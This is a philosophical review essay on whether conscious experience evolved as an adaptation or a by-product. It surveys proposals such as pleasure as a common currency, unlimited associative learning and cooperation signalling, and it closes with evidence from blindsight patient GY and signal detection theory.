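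These criteria make experience a candidate by-product, but they are weak evidence that it is one. Useful traits also meet the criterion of not being harmful on balance. The lack of an agreed function may only reflect how little anyone knows about experience, which is hard to study. And the suggested law needed to link useful brains to experience is a guess.

Everett (2014), in *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness*, argues that introspective consciousness probably evolved as a by-product of our ability to represent what other people are thinking and feeling. Selection could have favoured that ability because it is useful to a social animal. But introspection is awareness of one's own mental states, and an animal might feel pain without being able to introspect, so Everett's proposal may leave much of experience unexplained.

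The by-product or accident view has the odd consequence that some people might have experience and others lack it, as some people have blue eyes and others brown. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini accept this consequence. If experience spread by drift, it may not have spread to everyone. The people without it need not be exact duplicates of the rest of us, because they might do everything that matters for survival and reproduction just as well but differ in some biologically useless way that experience affects.

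Not every version of the view has this consequence. If a law of nature ties experience to complex brains, then everyone with a normal human brain is conscious, just as everyone with a normal human retina has a blind spot. Conscious and unconscious people could coexist only if experience depended on some feature that can vary among people whose brains work equally well. Anyone who finds it unbelievable that some of their neighbours are not conscious has a reason to prefer the by-product version to the accident version.

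### The argument from complexity

Nichols and Grantham try to show that experience is an adaptation without first finding out what it does. They explain why comparing related species that differ in some trait, a standard method in biology, is of little help. For example, chimpanzees have much larger testes than gorillas. Female chimpanzees often mate with several males, while only one male gorilla has access to the females, so large testes probably evolved because they help a male's sperm compete with rivals' sperm. Data from other primates fit this explanation. To apply this method to experience, we would need to know which species have it and which of their relatives do not. There is no good test for that, and if all vertebrates are conscious, experience may have evolved only once.

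Nichols and Grantham turn instead to complexity. Klein relied on the detailed pattern of our pleasures and pains, but they look at the structure that delivers information to experience, which they compare with the lateral line of fish. The lateral line is a system of channels along the body that contains many small organs, each connected to a nerve. The arrangement is the same throughout a species, and biologists concluded that it must have a function before they knew what the function was. They later discovered that it detects currents and pressure waves from moving objects, such as prey. Such a structure takes energy to build, so if it were useless it should degenerate. This seems to have happened in hagfish, which burrow in mud. One genus has lost its lateral line entirely, while another, which may spend less time in burrows, sometimes has one.

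Nichols and Grantham argue that experience has a similar structure. It brings sights, sounds and bodily sensations together, and brain damage can remove one kind of information from it while the others continue to arrive. People with blindsight can guess correctly about things they do not consciously see, yet they hear and feel normally. A patient with "numbsense" can make accurate guesses about touches on a hand that she cannot feel. People with achromatopsia say that they see only in black and white, but they can still discriminate some colours. Nichols and Grantham infer that many separate channels lead into a system for experience. They argue that these channels must consist of nerve tissue, which takes resources to build and maintain, and that selection would not have maintained it without some benefit. They described such a system to several biologists, who all said they would expect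 it to be an adaptation.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini object that the brain might combine the information unconsciously, with experience appearing afterwards as a by-product. Nichols and Grantham had considered a similar objection, that experience is complex only because access consciousness is. They answered that anyone who says this must first show that the system for access is physically distinct from the system for experience. But if experience is a by-product, there need not be any system for experience. The energy that Nichols and Grantham mention goes to wiring that carries information, and no one disputes that selection favoured such wiring.

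Stieg (2009), in *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?*, finds an inconsistency in how Nichols and Grantham use the medical cases. They agree with Block that patients with blindsight cannot show us the function of experience, because these patients have lost access to the information as well as the experience of it. Stieg argues that the patients cannot show us the structure of experience for the same reason, since the damaged channels might lead to a system for access. He also doubts that there is a single system for access or experience. A brain injury may weaken a signal without blocking a channel, and perhaps people become aware of a signal only when it is strong enough. Stieg quotes the neuropsychologist Martha Farah, who concluded in 1997 that there was no evidence for a dedicated awareness system separate from the systems for perceiving and thinking.

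Nichols and Grantham also reply that if the system that gives rise to experience contributes to access as well, then it is an adaptation for access. This seems correct about the system. Whether it is also correct about the feeling depends on whether the feeling and the brain activity are the same thing. If they are not, the system's complexity is no evidence either way about whether the feeling was useful.

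Mikhalevich accepts that biologists have some reason to think a complex, resource-intensive trait is an adaptation before they know its function. But she thinks we do not yet have independent evidence that experience is either complex or resource-intensive. Brains are complex, and so are the debates about consciousness, but experience itself might be quite simple. People may assume it is complex because their own experience matters so much to them.

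She also warns against assuming that all experience has the same history. Some theories of its evolution focus on sensory experience, such as the look of a face, and others on affective experience, such as pain or fear. Fitch and colleagues summarise her as arguing that one could be an adaptation and the other its by-product. The arguments may also be stronger for one kind than for the other. We can fairly easily imagine a brain that uses colours to find fruit without experiencing colour. Many people find it harder to imagine what would make an animal care about an injury that did not feel bad. Mikhalevich does not treat this as decisive, because whether valence has to be felt is disputed. Snails and their relatives have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive, and some biologists suspect that it has too few nerve cells to produce feelings.

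### Would a function for experience rule out zombies?

Fitch and colleagues argue that if experience has a function that nothing else in the organism performs, a creature without experience could not perform that function, and its behaviour would eventually differ from ours. Discovering such a function would therefore undermine what they call the "zombic hunch", the intuition that an organism could behave exactly like a conscious being while feeling nothing. The doubts about selection raised so far have relied on imagining such an organism. As initial evidence that experience has a function, Fitch and colleagues point out that people with disturbances of consciousness, in schizophrenia or dementia for example, often behave in ways that do not serve them well.

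They admit that asking what experience is for could look like begging the question, since the zombie thought experiment is supposed to show that experience and behaviour are independent. But their claim is conditional, and someone who believes in zombies can agree that if feeling does something indispensable, creatures without it will behave differently. The difficulty is showing that feeling does something indispensable. For any function a biologist proposes, the believer in zombies can say that the brain state performs it and the feeling only accompanies the brain state. The same reply applies to evidence from disturbances of consciousness, because whatever disturbs a patient's experience also disturbs the brain. Simply insisting that the feeling performs the function would beg the question.

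We can imagine a zombie, a creature that behaves just as we do without feeling anything, but that is poor evidence that nature could produce one. People can also imagine blood flowing after the heart stops pumping, and no one concludes that the heart does nothing. Zombies would show that experience does nothing in us only if removing the feeling left everything else unchanged, and anyone who thinks experience is useful denies that it would.

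The reply also works better against some zombies than others. If weak adaptationism is true and animals like us cannot learn to avoid danger without felt pain, a creature built like us but lacking pain would soon be injured. A robot of a completely different design might still learn as well as we do and feel nothing. Showing that experience has a function in animals would therefore refute the idea that evolution could have left it out of our brains and changed nothing else, but it would not show that every intelligent creature has to be conscious.

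Fitch and colleagues do not think the zombie argument settles the question. They compare the mystery of consciousness with the mystery of life, which people once attributed to a divine spark or vital force and which biologists now explain as a collection of material processes. The comparison is a reason for patience, but the two cases may differ. Much of the mystery of life was about what living things do, such as growing, healing and reproducing, and biologists solved it by explaining how they do it. Those who find zombies conceivable think that one could explain everything a conscious animal does without explaining why it feels anything.

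### The argument from machines

Imaginary zombies might matter less to this question if real machines could do what we do without experience. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argue against strong adaptationism partly by pointing to machines, which by 2015 already performed many mental functions without appearing to be conscious. They say we can explain everything these machines do without mentioning experience. A strong adaptationist would have to say that a machine able to perform every human mental function either would be conscious or could not be built. Flanagan and Polger had gone further in 1995, when they credited artificial intelligence researchers with "creating zombies in our midst".

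In 2015, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini called human-level machine intelligence somewhat speculative. It is much less speculative now. As of 2026, machines can converse fluently, complete long programming tasks and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, although they are still worse than people at some kinds of work. A strong adaptationist who thinks that reasoning or planning requires experience therefore has far more to explain now.

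But the machines are counterexamples only if they lack experience, and this is disputed. Fitch and colleagues say that a theory of what consciousness does would affect current debates about consciousness in artificial intelligence and about whether a language model can suffer abuse. Being able to explain a machine's behaviour without mentioning experience does not show that the machine has none. A complete account of the nerve cells in someone's arm and brain might explain why they pulled their hand off a stove without mentioning pain, but the burn could still have hurt. Functionalists hold that a machine in the right functional states does feel something, so assuming that such a machine feels nothing means assuming that functionalism is false. What machines say about themselves is not much help either, because a machine that learned its language from human beings could have learned to talk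 about experience from them, as Moody allowed a zombie could.

Even if we knew that no machine felt anything, this would count only against strong adaptationism. It would show that engineered devices can reason, plan or learn without experience, which weak adaptationists don't deny. Experience could still help animals do these things, just as feathers help birds fly even though aeroplanes fly without them.

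## What might experience be for?

If feeling helps animals, we still need to know what it helps them do. Fitch and colleagues find wide agreement that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible, but that is too vague to explain much. A November 2025 special issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* contains more specific proposals. Some contributors think consciousness helps animals weigh competing needs, while others connect it with learning or with life in groups. One contributor, Antonella Tramacere, suggests that when time seems to slow down during an accident, the mind gains extra moments in which to act.

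All these proposals face the difficulty of showing that the benefit comes from the feeling, and not just from a functional state that one could describe without mentioning feeling.

### Pleasure and pain as a common currency

Animals often have several needs at once, and satisfying one can mean neglecting another. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals compare their options by how pleasant or unpleasant each one is. Pleasure would then work as a common currency for needs as different as food, warmth and safety.

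Suppose a hungry mouse could leave its nest on a cold night to look for seeds. If relieving its hunger adds 6 units of pleasure, the cold subtracts 2 and the fear of owls subtracts 3, the total is 1 and the mouse goes. If it hears an owl and its fear rises to 8, the total is minus 4 and the mouse stays. A mouse that knew only that it preferred food to warmth and safety to food could not tell whether a meal was worth both a chill and a small risk. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* therefore reserves the term for a scale that represents how much better one option is than another. Animals can also choose in cruder ways, such as following fixed rules or repeating what they have done most often.

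*Levels of Valence* reviews evidence that people's choices fit Cabanac's idea. For instance, volunteers walking on a treadmill chose speeds and slopes that reflected the sum of the chest and leg discomfort they had reported earlier.

Brown and Birch (2024), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, apply the idea to other animals. Hermit crabs decide flexibly, according to their circumstances, whether to leave their shell for another one and whether to fight if the other shell is occupied. But critics point out that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a very simple nervous system, also makes trade-offs. Brown and Birch reply that the worm's trade-offs are relatively inflexible and don't require experience, any more than a bacterium's do when it moves towards one chemical and away from another.

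However, the difference between flexible and inflexible trade-offs is one of function. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines the currency without mentioning feeling, as a single scale for the expected goodness or badness of the alternatives. Pleasure is also only one candidate for what the scale measures. Spurrett, in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, lists others that scientists have proposed, including biological fitness, reward and what economists call utility. As *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* observes, Cabanac's proposal could explain how animals choose and still not show that they consciously feel pleasure whenever they do.

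One way to give feeling a role is to treat a valenced experience as a command. Mikhalevich quotes Birch's suggestion that a pleasant experience is a command to get more of "this", where "this" is the experience itself. Without the experience, the command would refer to nothing. But an unfelt brain state could presumably also work as a command to prolong or end itself. In *On Valence*, Carruthers rejects the command theory and argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal. This makes it easier to understand how valence could serve as a currency for comparing options, since comparing them requires information about their value. But it is even less clear why that information would have to be felt.

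Providing a common currency is therefore a plausible function for pleasure and pain. In people, felt pleasure and discomfort seem to correlate with the values that guide choice. To conclude that the feeling itself performs this function, we need a further reason to think that the feeling and the value are the same, or that the brain uses the feeling to work out the value.

### Unlimited associative learning

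Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg approach the subject through the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti listed eight capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that most scientists would accept as enough for minimal life. He then looked for a single observable capacity that requires all eight, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to form lineages that vary in an open-ended way. If you found unlimited heredity on another planet, you could work backwards to the simplest living system that would make it possible.

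Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, do the same for experience. Their list also has eight items, which overlap:

- perceiving an object as a whole while still distinguishing its parts, as when an apple looks red and round
- giving the same thing a different value in different conditions
- attending to some information and excluding the rest
- representing the world, the body and the relations between them
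- holding on to what one perceives for a time
- controlling the body flexibly
- telling oneself apart from the rest of the world
- making information available throughout the brain

Unlimited associative learning is the capacity that is supposed to guarantee all of these. In ordinary associative learning, an animal connects one event with another, such as a smell with food. An animal with the unlimited kind can learn about new combinations of features, for example that a fruit is good to eat only if it has a certain colour, shape and smell. It can revise the value of such a combination when conditions change. It can learn when the reward comes some time after the signal, which requires it to keep the signal in mind. It can also build on what it has learned, so that something it associates with food can serve as a reward when it learns about something else.

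According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, a brain needs several connected systems to do this. It has to sense, move, store memories of whole events, and assign a value to any combination of inputs, and all of this information has to come together in a central unit. They note that this structure resembles the one described by global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

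*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) calls this kind of learning a transition marker, a sign that a lineage has crossed from unconscious to conscious life. An earlier paper, *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016), also calls it the driver of that change. These claims are separate, because such learning could be a reliable sign of feeling even if feeling contributed nothing to it. To be the driver, it must have been what selection favoured when conscious brains evolved. Selection would favour it because an animal that can learn about almost anything can adjust within its own lifetime to dangers and foods its ancestors never met.

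Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, are sympathetic to the idea that experience has a function, but they object that unlimited associative learning does not appear to require experience. One could describe a brain doing all eight things on the list without mentioning how anything feels. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that experience consists of the processes behind the eight capacities, as being alive consists of metabolism, growth and the rest, and is not something extra that those processes produce. If they are right, whatever selected for the learning system also selected for experience. Otherwise, experience could still be a by-product of learning, even if their history is accurate in every detail.

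### Mental selection

In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg add that once conscious animals existed, their choices changed the evolution of the organisms around them. They call this mental selection and place it between ordinary natural selection and people's deliberate breeding of plants and animals. Darwin had already suggested that selection through mate choice requires mental states such as desires. If females prefer males with more intricate displays, those males will have more offspring. If predators recognise prey as whole patterns, prey whose camouflage breaks up or hides the pattern will be more likely to survive. Even organisms that feel nothing can evolve differently because conscious animals eat or avoid them.

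This may be a real feature of evolution, but it doesn't explain why experience spread. A female's taste in displays affects which males reproduce, but that doesn't mean it helps her to reproduce. The taste also may not have to be felt. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry give the peacock's tail as an example of sexual selection that can be explained without appeal to experience. A peahen whose brain ranked tails without her enjoying them would make the same choices and exert the same pressure on peacocks. Jablonka and Ginsburg would reply that a brain able to recognise and evaluate such complex patterns is already conscious, so the case again depends on their claim about what experience consists of.

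### Feelings as goals

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry start with the value of experience to the subject. A hospital can feed a patient through a drip, but most patients would rather eat a meal, even a bad one. The meal has a value for them beyond its nutrients, but only because they experience it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry argue that every experience has some value of this kind, positive or negative, and that people and some other animals act to have certain experiences and avoid others.

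In a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, someone offers you a large reward to become a zombie and carry on your life exactly as before. Most people would refuse. This is good evidence that we value experience, but not that experience helped our ancestors survive. Bidner and Francois argue in *The Evolution of Consciousness* that the value we place on our inner lives is irrelevant to evolution unless having them affects survival or reproduction.

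*The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025), which Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry co-wrote, proposes in evolutionary terms that feelings guide animals because they can't observe their own fitness. Fitness depends on matters such as how many descendants an animal will leave compared with others, whereas feelings are more accessible. Hunger, for example, signals that the animal's body is in a bad state and pushes it to look for food. The animal doesn't need to know anything about reproduction if, as Spencer thought, selection has already matched its feelings to what helps and harms it.

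People jerk a hand away from a hot stove before they feel the burn, so the pain comes too late to cause the first movement. Moncoucy and colleagues think the pain serves to make the person care about what happened and avoid it in future. They point to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people can say where they have been hurt but are not bothered by it and do little to protect themselves. These patients show that sensing an injury is not enough to make someone guard against it. But the condition typically results from brain damage or from drugs that alter how the brain processes emotion, so we can't tell whether the lack of concern comes from the missing unpleasantness or the altered processing. And since the patients still feel something, the evidence concerns the value of unpleasantness rather than of experience in general.

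Once feelings guide behaviour, animals can start to pursue the feelings themselves. People jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill, and eat junk food that they know is bad for them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also mention crows that slide down roofs, and dogs that repeatedly drag a plank up a snowy slope to ride down on it. They see this pursuit as a source of freedom, because such animals have their own reasons for acting, which can conflict with survival.

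It is not obvious why selection would favour that freedom, since a parachutist who dies young leaves fewer children. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry reply that animals which enjoy new experiences will explore and invent, and they credit this drive with helping humans to live in almost every environment on Earth. The drive might help on average even though particular thrills are dangerous. Alternatively, thrill-seeking could be a by-product of using feelings as a guide, just as a taste for sugar that helped our ancestors find fruit now leads people to eat too many sweets. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also admit that their proposal does not satisfactorily explain what some bad experiences, such as chronic pain, are for.

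An animal could have an unfelt internal signal that rose when it ate and fell when it was injured, and act to keep the signal high. Some computer programs already learn by maximising a reward in this way. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry argue that such a reward means nothing to the program, because there is no one for whom it is rewarding. They also say that zombies would lack the motivation to do anything. But earlier in the same paper they use Siewert's thought experiment, in which a zombie carries on living just as you do. If motivation means felt caring, a zombie lacks it by definition, but this leaves open whether the lack would change its behaviour. We can't assume that a zombie would have no motivation if the word means whatever gets an animal moving.

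Moncoucy and colleagues are more careful. They accept that something without experience could in principle carry out each of the processes they describe, but regard this as only a logical possibility, which either would require a different evolutionary history from ours or is pure speculation. This is a reasonable defence of the view that feeling carries out these processes in animals like us, but opponents who think the brain's unfelt signals carry them out are given no reason to change their minds.

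### Making life matter

Nicholas Humphrey holds a similar view, but he starts from vision. Fitch and colleagues describe his work with Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been surgically removed. She learned to use her eyes to guide her behaviour remarkably well, although she seemed to lack visual experience. Humphrey concluded that using visual information is different from having visual sensations, and that the sensations must be for something else.

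Humphrey suggests that sensations began as bodily reactions. An early animal might have reacted to a touch or a chemical by moving the part of its body that was stimulated. When an animal's brain sends a command to its muscles, it can keep a copy, and Humphrey thinks these copies let some animals react internally without moving. In his view, this private reaction became a sensation, and its function is to make what is happening matter to the individual, who might otherwise ignore it. He adds that sensations seem to last for a short but important time, the "thick moment", which gives the animal a present in which things matter.

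An animal might well neglect itself if nothing mattered to it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry cite a blind patient who could walk round obstacles in a corridor without seeing them, yet still relied on a guide in everyday life, even after researchers had told him of his ability. Perhaps he left this information unused because no experience came with it. But a stimulus can "matter" in the sense that the brain gives it priority, remembers it and acts on it, or in the sense that the subject feels concerned. An alarm signal could be hard to ignore even if it were unfelt. Humphrey's proposal therefore needs evidence that felt concern gives a stimulus its priority, rather than merely accompanying it.

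### Finding partners you can trust

Other proposals place the benefit of experience in relations between animals. In the 2025 issue, Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller suggest that selection first favoured feeling because it kept groups together. An animal that felt distress when separated from its companions and pleasure on rejoining them would stay close and pay attention to what they did. Andrews and Miller cite evidence that many animals will put up with bodily pain to relieve social pain. The earlier difficulty remains, because an unfelt attraction to companions might also hold a group together.

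The economists Chris Bidner and Patrick Francois try to avoid the difficulty by granting that experience does nothing for an individual considered alone. In their model, a brain state causes an animal's behaviour in a given situation and may also cause an experience. The experience is only a label for the brain state and has no effect on the behaviour it accompanies. An unconscious animal has no labels, a minimally conscious one has a single label that goes with only some of its brain states, and an animal with a rich inner life has many labels.

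The labels nevertheless contain information about character. People inclined to cooperate feel guilty when they cheat a partner, while others feel little or no guilt. If people describe their inner lives, cooperators can recognise each other and team up. Non-cooperators would like to join them, so they pretend to have the same feelings. But they have to learn what a cooperator would feel in many different situations, which takes more effort the richer a cooperator's inner life is.

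Partners then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The payoffs below, chosen to illustrate the model, are what each individual gains from the partnership.

| | With a cooperator | With a non-cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator gains | 4 | 0 |
| A non-cooperator gains | 7 | 1 |

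In an unconscious population, nobody can tell cooperators from non-cooperators. Non-cooperators always do better, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up with a payoff of 1.

Suppose some animals now acquire a simple inner life and can describe it to one another, and that a non-cooperator loses 2 by faking the description. If half of these animals are cooperators and the other half are fakers, a cooperator gains 2 on average. A faker gains 4 on average but loses 2 by faking, so it also ends up with 2. The balance is stable because faking becomes more advantageous when cooperators become more common and less advantageous when they become rarer. Every animal in this group gains 1 more than its unconscious relatives do. An inner life will therefore spread if its biological burden, such as the energy it uses, reduces an animal's gain by less than 1.

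If a richer inner life raises the penalty for faking to 2.5, the balance shifts to three cooperators in every four animals and the average gain rises to 3. Selection keeps favouring richer experience as long as each addition brings a net gain. When the penalty is 3 or more, cooperators take over completely, and a still richer inner life would be a waste. When it is less than 1.5, cooperators die out and experience never evolves. The model also requires non-cooperators to benefit more than cooperators do from having a cooperative partner (here 6 compared with 4). Otherwise one type eliminates the other and inner lives stop becoming richer.

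Bidner and Francois try to accept that experience has no effects and still give it a use. In their account, guilt has no effect on the act of cheating it accompanies, but it gives people something to talk about later, and talking about it helps them find partners. They acknowledge that evolution could not favour experience unless it affected some behaviour.

Bidner and Francois defend the idea that experience does nothing by quoting Gutfreund, who asks how feelings could cause behaviour if unconscious brain circuits already fully cause it. But talking is behaviour too, and brain circuits also move a speaker's lips and tongue. If Gutfreund's question shows that guilt cannot affect what a thief's hands do, it also shows that guilt cannot affect what the thief says about it afterwards. Bidner and Francois's theory is compatible with the claim that experience is useless to an individual in isolation,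 but not with the claim that it has no effect at all.

Their model also doesn't require the labels to be felt. If a cooperator's brain tagged its state after cheating with an unfelt label, and used that label to produce a detailed and truthful report, other cooperators could recognise it just as easily. The mathematics would be the same, since it includes only the number of labels and the burden they impose. Bidner and Francois concede that they have not shown that social dilemmas make consciousness necessary, only that something much like it would evolve. Nor does the model require any particular label to be pleasant or unpleasant. Cheating could feel delightful to cooperators and dull to everyone else, and their reports would still distinguish them.

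The theory fits the fact that feelings are private, since there would be no need for reports if everyone could observe feelings directly. It can also explain why people care so much about what others feel. But it has trouble explaining most experience, such as seeing red or hearing rain, which reveals nothing about whether someone will cheat. Bidner and Francois answer that people need shared experiences to establish that they are talking about the same situation. That might explain some of these experiences, but seeing red would be an inefficient way to provide background for conversation, and many animals that seem to see colours never converse.

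### Is the contrast between feeling and function a false one?

Several of these writers would object that the question is badly posed, because a feeling and its functional state are the same thing. Jablonka and Ginsburg imply this when they say that experience consists of the processes behind their eight capacities. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry say that Block's distinction between access and experience has misled people, because we can have two concepts of one thing. They cite the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that a system that can tell two colours apart, and knows directly that it is doing so by sight and not by touch, would have to say there is something it is like to see the difference. They also quote the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who calls an unconscious feeling a contradiction in terms.

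Solms is right that feelings are, by definition, felt, but this doesn't help much. An opponent can agree and suggest that some state other than a feeling guides behaviour. Clark's argument is more substantial, but it shows at most that such a system would say it had experiences, and the two sides disagree about whether it would be correct.

If feeling and function are the same thing, the difficulty that these proposals share disappears. But finding a useful function is not evidence that the two are the same. People who accept that they are the same and people who deny it can agree, for example, that a common currency is useful. The proposals also differ on which function to identify with experience. It might be weighing needs, open-ended learning or reporting inner states, and a brain could do one of these without the others. Anyone who equates feeling with function still has to explain why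 they chose one of these functions and why they think it is identical with feeling.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also borrow an argument from the philosopher Christian List. Many different patterns of brain activity can underlie the same mental state. If someone would have acted in the same way whichever of these patterns had occurred, then the mental state, not the exact pattern, made the difference to the action. This is a good reason to think that states of the whole organism can be causes. But a functional state is also a state of the whole organism that many patterns of activity can underlie, so we cannot tell from this argument whether the way a mental state feels contributes anything.

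Colin Klein and Andrew Barron suggest a more practical response. They study how insect brains compare the expected values of possible actions, and they assume that the mechanism that makes the comparison is a basis for experience. According to Fitch and colleagues, Klein and Barron liken this to the geneticist T. H. Morgan's early assumption that chromosomes are the basis of heredity, which was speculative but led to much successful research. This is a sensible way to choose experiments, but an assumption about the basis of experience is much harder to check than Morgan's, which predicted the traits offspring would inherit and could be tested by counting them.

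### Which animals would be conscious?

The proposals at least differ about which animals have experiences. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), quotes their conclusion that consciousness is common to "all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopod molluscs". Arthropods include insects and crabs, and cephalopods include octopuses. On their view, experience evolved at least three times, first a little over 500 million years ago, around the time of the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record. In the book, Ginsburg and Jablonka present consciousness as the driving force of that explosion. In 2025 they describe mental selection more modestly, as one of several factors.

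Humphrey attributes experience only to birds and mammals, so he has to say that a fish or a bee can learn and choose without feeling anything. Bidner and Francois expect experience only where unrelated animals cooperate, and they think it may have evolved only in humans. They doubt that ants feel anything, because ants make sacrifices for close relatives, who share their genes and don't need to prove that they are trustworthy. On their view, a solitary octopus would not be conscious, however cleverly it learned.

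The common-currency proposal gives a less definite answer. Brown and Birch's discussion favours hermit crabs over nematodes, but there may be no sharp boundary between flexible and inflexible trade-offs. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* suggests animals differ in how rich their valenced experience is. Some may constantly evaluate small changes in their bodies and surroundings, as people do, while others may respond only to more significant ones. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would look for behaviour that seems to have no purpose except enjoyment, such as the crows' sliding, although play can also train muscles and skills.

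If we knew that bees felt pain, we could reject Humphrey's account of which animals are conscious, and Bidner and Francois's theory would be seriously weakened. But the proposals differ on what would count as evidence that a bee feels pain. A defender of unlimited associative learning would test how bees learn, while Bidner and Francois would test whether bees cooperate with strangers, and each result would persuade only people who already accepted the theory behind the test. De Weerd and Dung argue that evolutionary reasoning cannot settle what consciousness does, and that theories of its function must be judged mainly by experiments on people and other animals. People can at least report whether they experienced something, so researchers can compare their behaviour with and without the experience.

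## What can people and animals do without experience?

The simplest responses to injury begin before any experience of it. A person pulls their hand off a hot stove before the burn hurts because the spinal cord sends a command straight to the arm muscles while the damage signal is still travelling to the brain. Some pain fibres conduct at only about one metre per second, so another, duller ache can arrive most of a second after the burn.

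Even the spinal cord can learn. The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026), mentions experiments in which rats with severed spinal cords and headless cockroaches learned from the consequences of their movements. In the best-known versions, a leg receives a shock whenever it hangs too low, and after a while it stays up. This counts against the idea that felt pain teaches animals to avoid harm, unless the cord itself feels something, as some physiologists of James's time believed. But keeping a leg raised is much simpler than remembering which stove was hot, and the harder kind of learning might still need feeling.

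A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt any. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections that adults noticed only later, because the child was limping or not using an arm. A boy from one of the families, who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances, died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

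These injuries show how much people depend on the system that produces pain, but they are weaker evidence that people depend on the feeling itself. The children had a mutation that disabled a channel their nerve fibres needed to signal damage, so they lost the detection of injury as well as the pain. A creature whose damage signals reached its brain and guided its behaviour without being felt might not have injured its tongue.

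The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence about what experience does. Whatever removes an experience also changes processing in the brain, so a lost ability may be due to the missing experience or to the changed processing. Pain asymbolia, in which people notice injuries but do not mind them, separates the two a little better. Researchers have mostly looked for a cleaner separation in vision, where the brain sometimes seems to process quite well a stimulus that the person reports not experiencing.

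### Blindsight

Much of what scientists know about blindsight comes from one man, known as GY. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain, and he said he had lost all vision to his right. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some conditions, when experimenters make him guess which way something on his right is moving, he is correct almost every time.

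If GY really sees nothing on his right, guessing the direction of movement does not require visual experience. But he failed a different task on that side. In *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, Persaud and Cowey (2008) showed him a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to report the opposite location. On his sighted side he did this well, and he improved as the contrast of the stripes increased. On his blind side he tended to name the pattern's actual location, and he made more errors as the contrast increased. At high contrast he chose the actual location 62% of the time when asked to avoid it and 64% of the time when asked to choose it.

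Persaud and Cowey concluded that GY processed the pattern unconsciously. The information biased his answer towards the pattern, but he could not use it to follow an instruction to give the opposite answer. This would be a clue to the function of experience, because an animal benefits from being able to override its first response, but the result comes from one person with a damaged brain.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips rejects the assumption that GY sees nothing. He thinks people with blindsight have weak and abnormal visual experiences, which they do not report because they are very cautious about what they count as seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how much evidence they require before saying it is there.

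To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that activity in a person's visual system varies at random, with an average of 0 when nothing is there, an average of 2 when a faint disc appears, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious person who says "I see it" only when the activity exceeds 3 will miss the disc on about 84% of its appearances. If we then present two intervals, one of which contains the disc, and ask which one it was, the same person can pick the interval with more activity and be right about 92% of the time. A single signal produces both sets of answers, although the results might look like unconscious detection. Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's threshold and found it about as strict as the one in this example.

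The same caution could explain GY's errors with the stripes. He might have chosen the location with the stronger signal, as he did in the ordinary task, and switched to the other one only when he thought he saw the pattern. If he hardly ever counted anything on his blind side as seen, he would rarely switch, and he would choose the wrong location more consistently as the pattern became clearer. Phillips also finds the rival explanation puzzling. GY's answers were deliberate choices, not reflexes, and if unconscious information can guide a deliberate choice, it is unclear why he could not reverse that choice. Researchers could test Phillips's account by strengthening the pattern further. If the account is right, GY should make fewer errors once the pattern is strong enough for him to say that he sees it.

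The best evidence for Phillips is how easily GY's reports change. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white patch at various places in his visual field. He almost never responded to patches on his blind side when they told him to press a button if he saw something, but he responded over large parts of that side when they told him to press it if he was aware of something. In another experiment, GY knew in advance where a black disc might appear. At two locations on his blind side, he detected it 98% and 97% of the time and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials.

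Defenders of unconscious vision can point out that, with stationary stimuli, GY is more sensitive when he chooses between two intervals than when he answers yes or no, even after a correction for his strict threshold. Caution alone does not explain this difference, which people with normal vision do not show. Phillips replies that GY's threshold may vary from trial to trial. This would make his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they are, but it would not affect his choices between intervals, which need no threshold. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later suggested this explanation and found some support for it in the order of his answers.

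Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. But they argue that in other cases patients' awareness is clearly worse than expected from their ability to discriminate stimuli. They also deny that every threshold concerns what a person is willing to say. A signal might have to pass a threshold within the visual system before the person experiences anything, so a stimulus could be strong enough to guide a guess but too weak to produce an experience.

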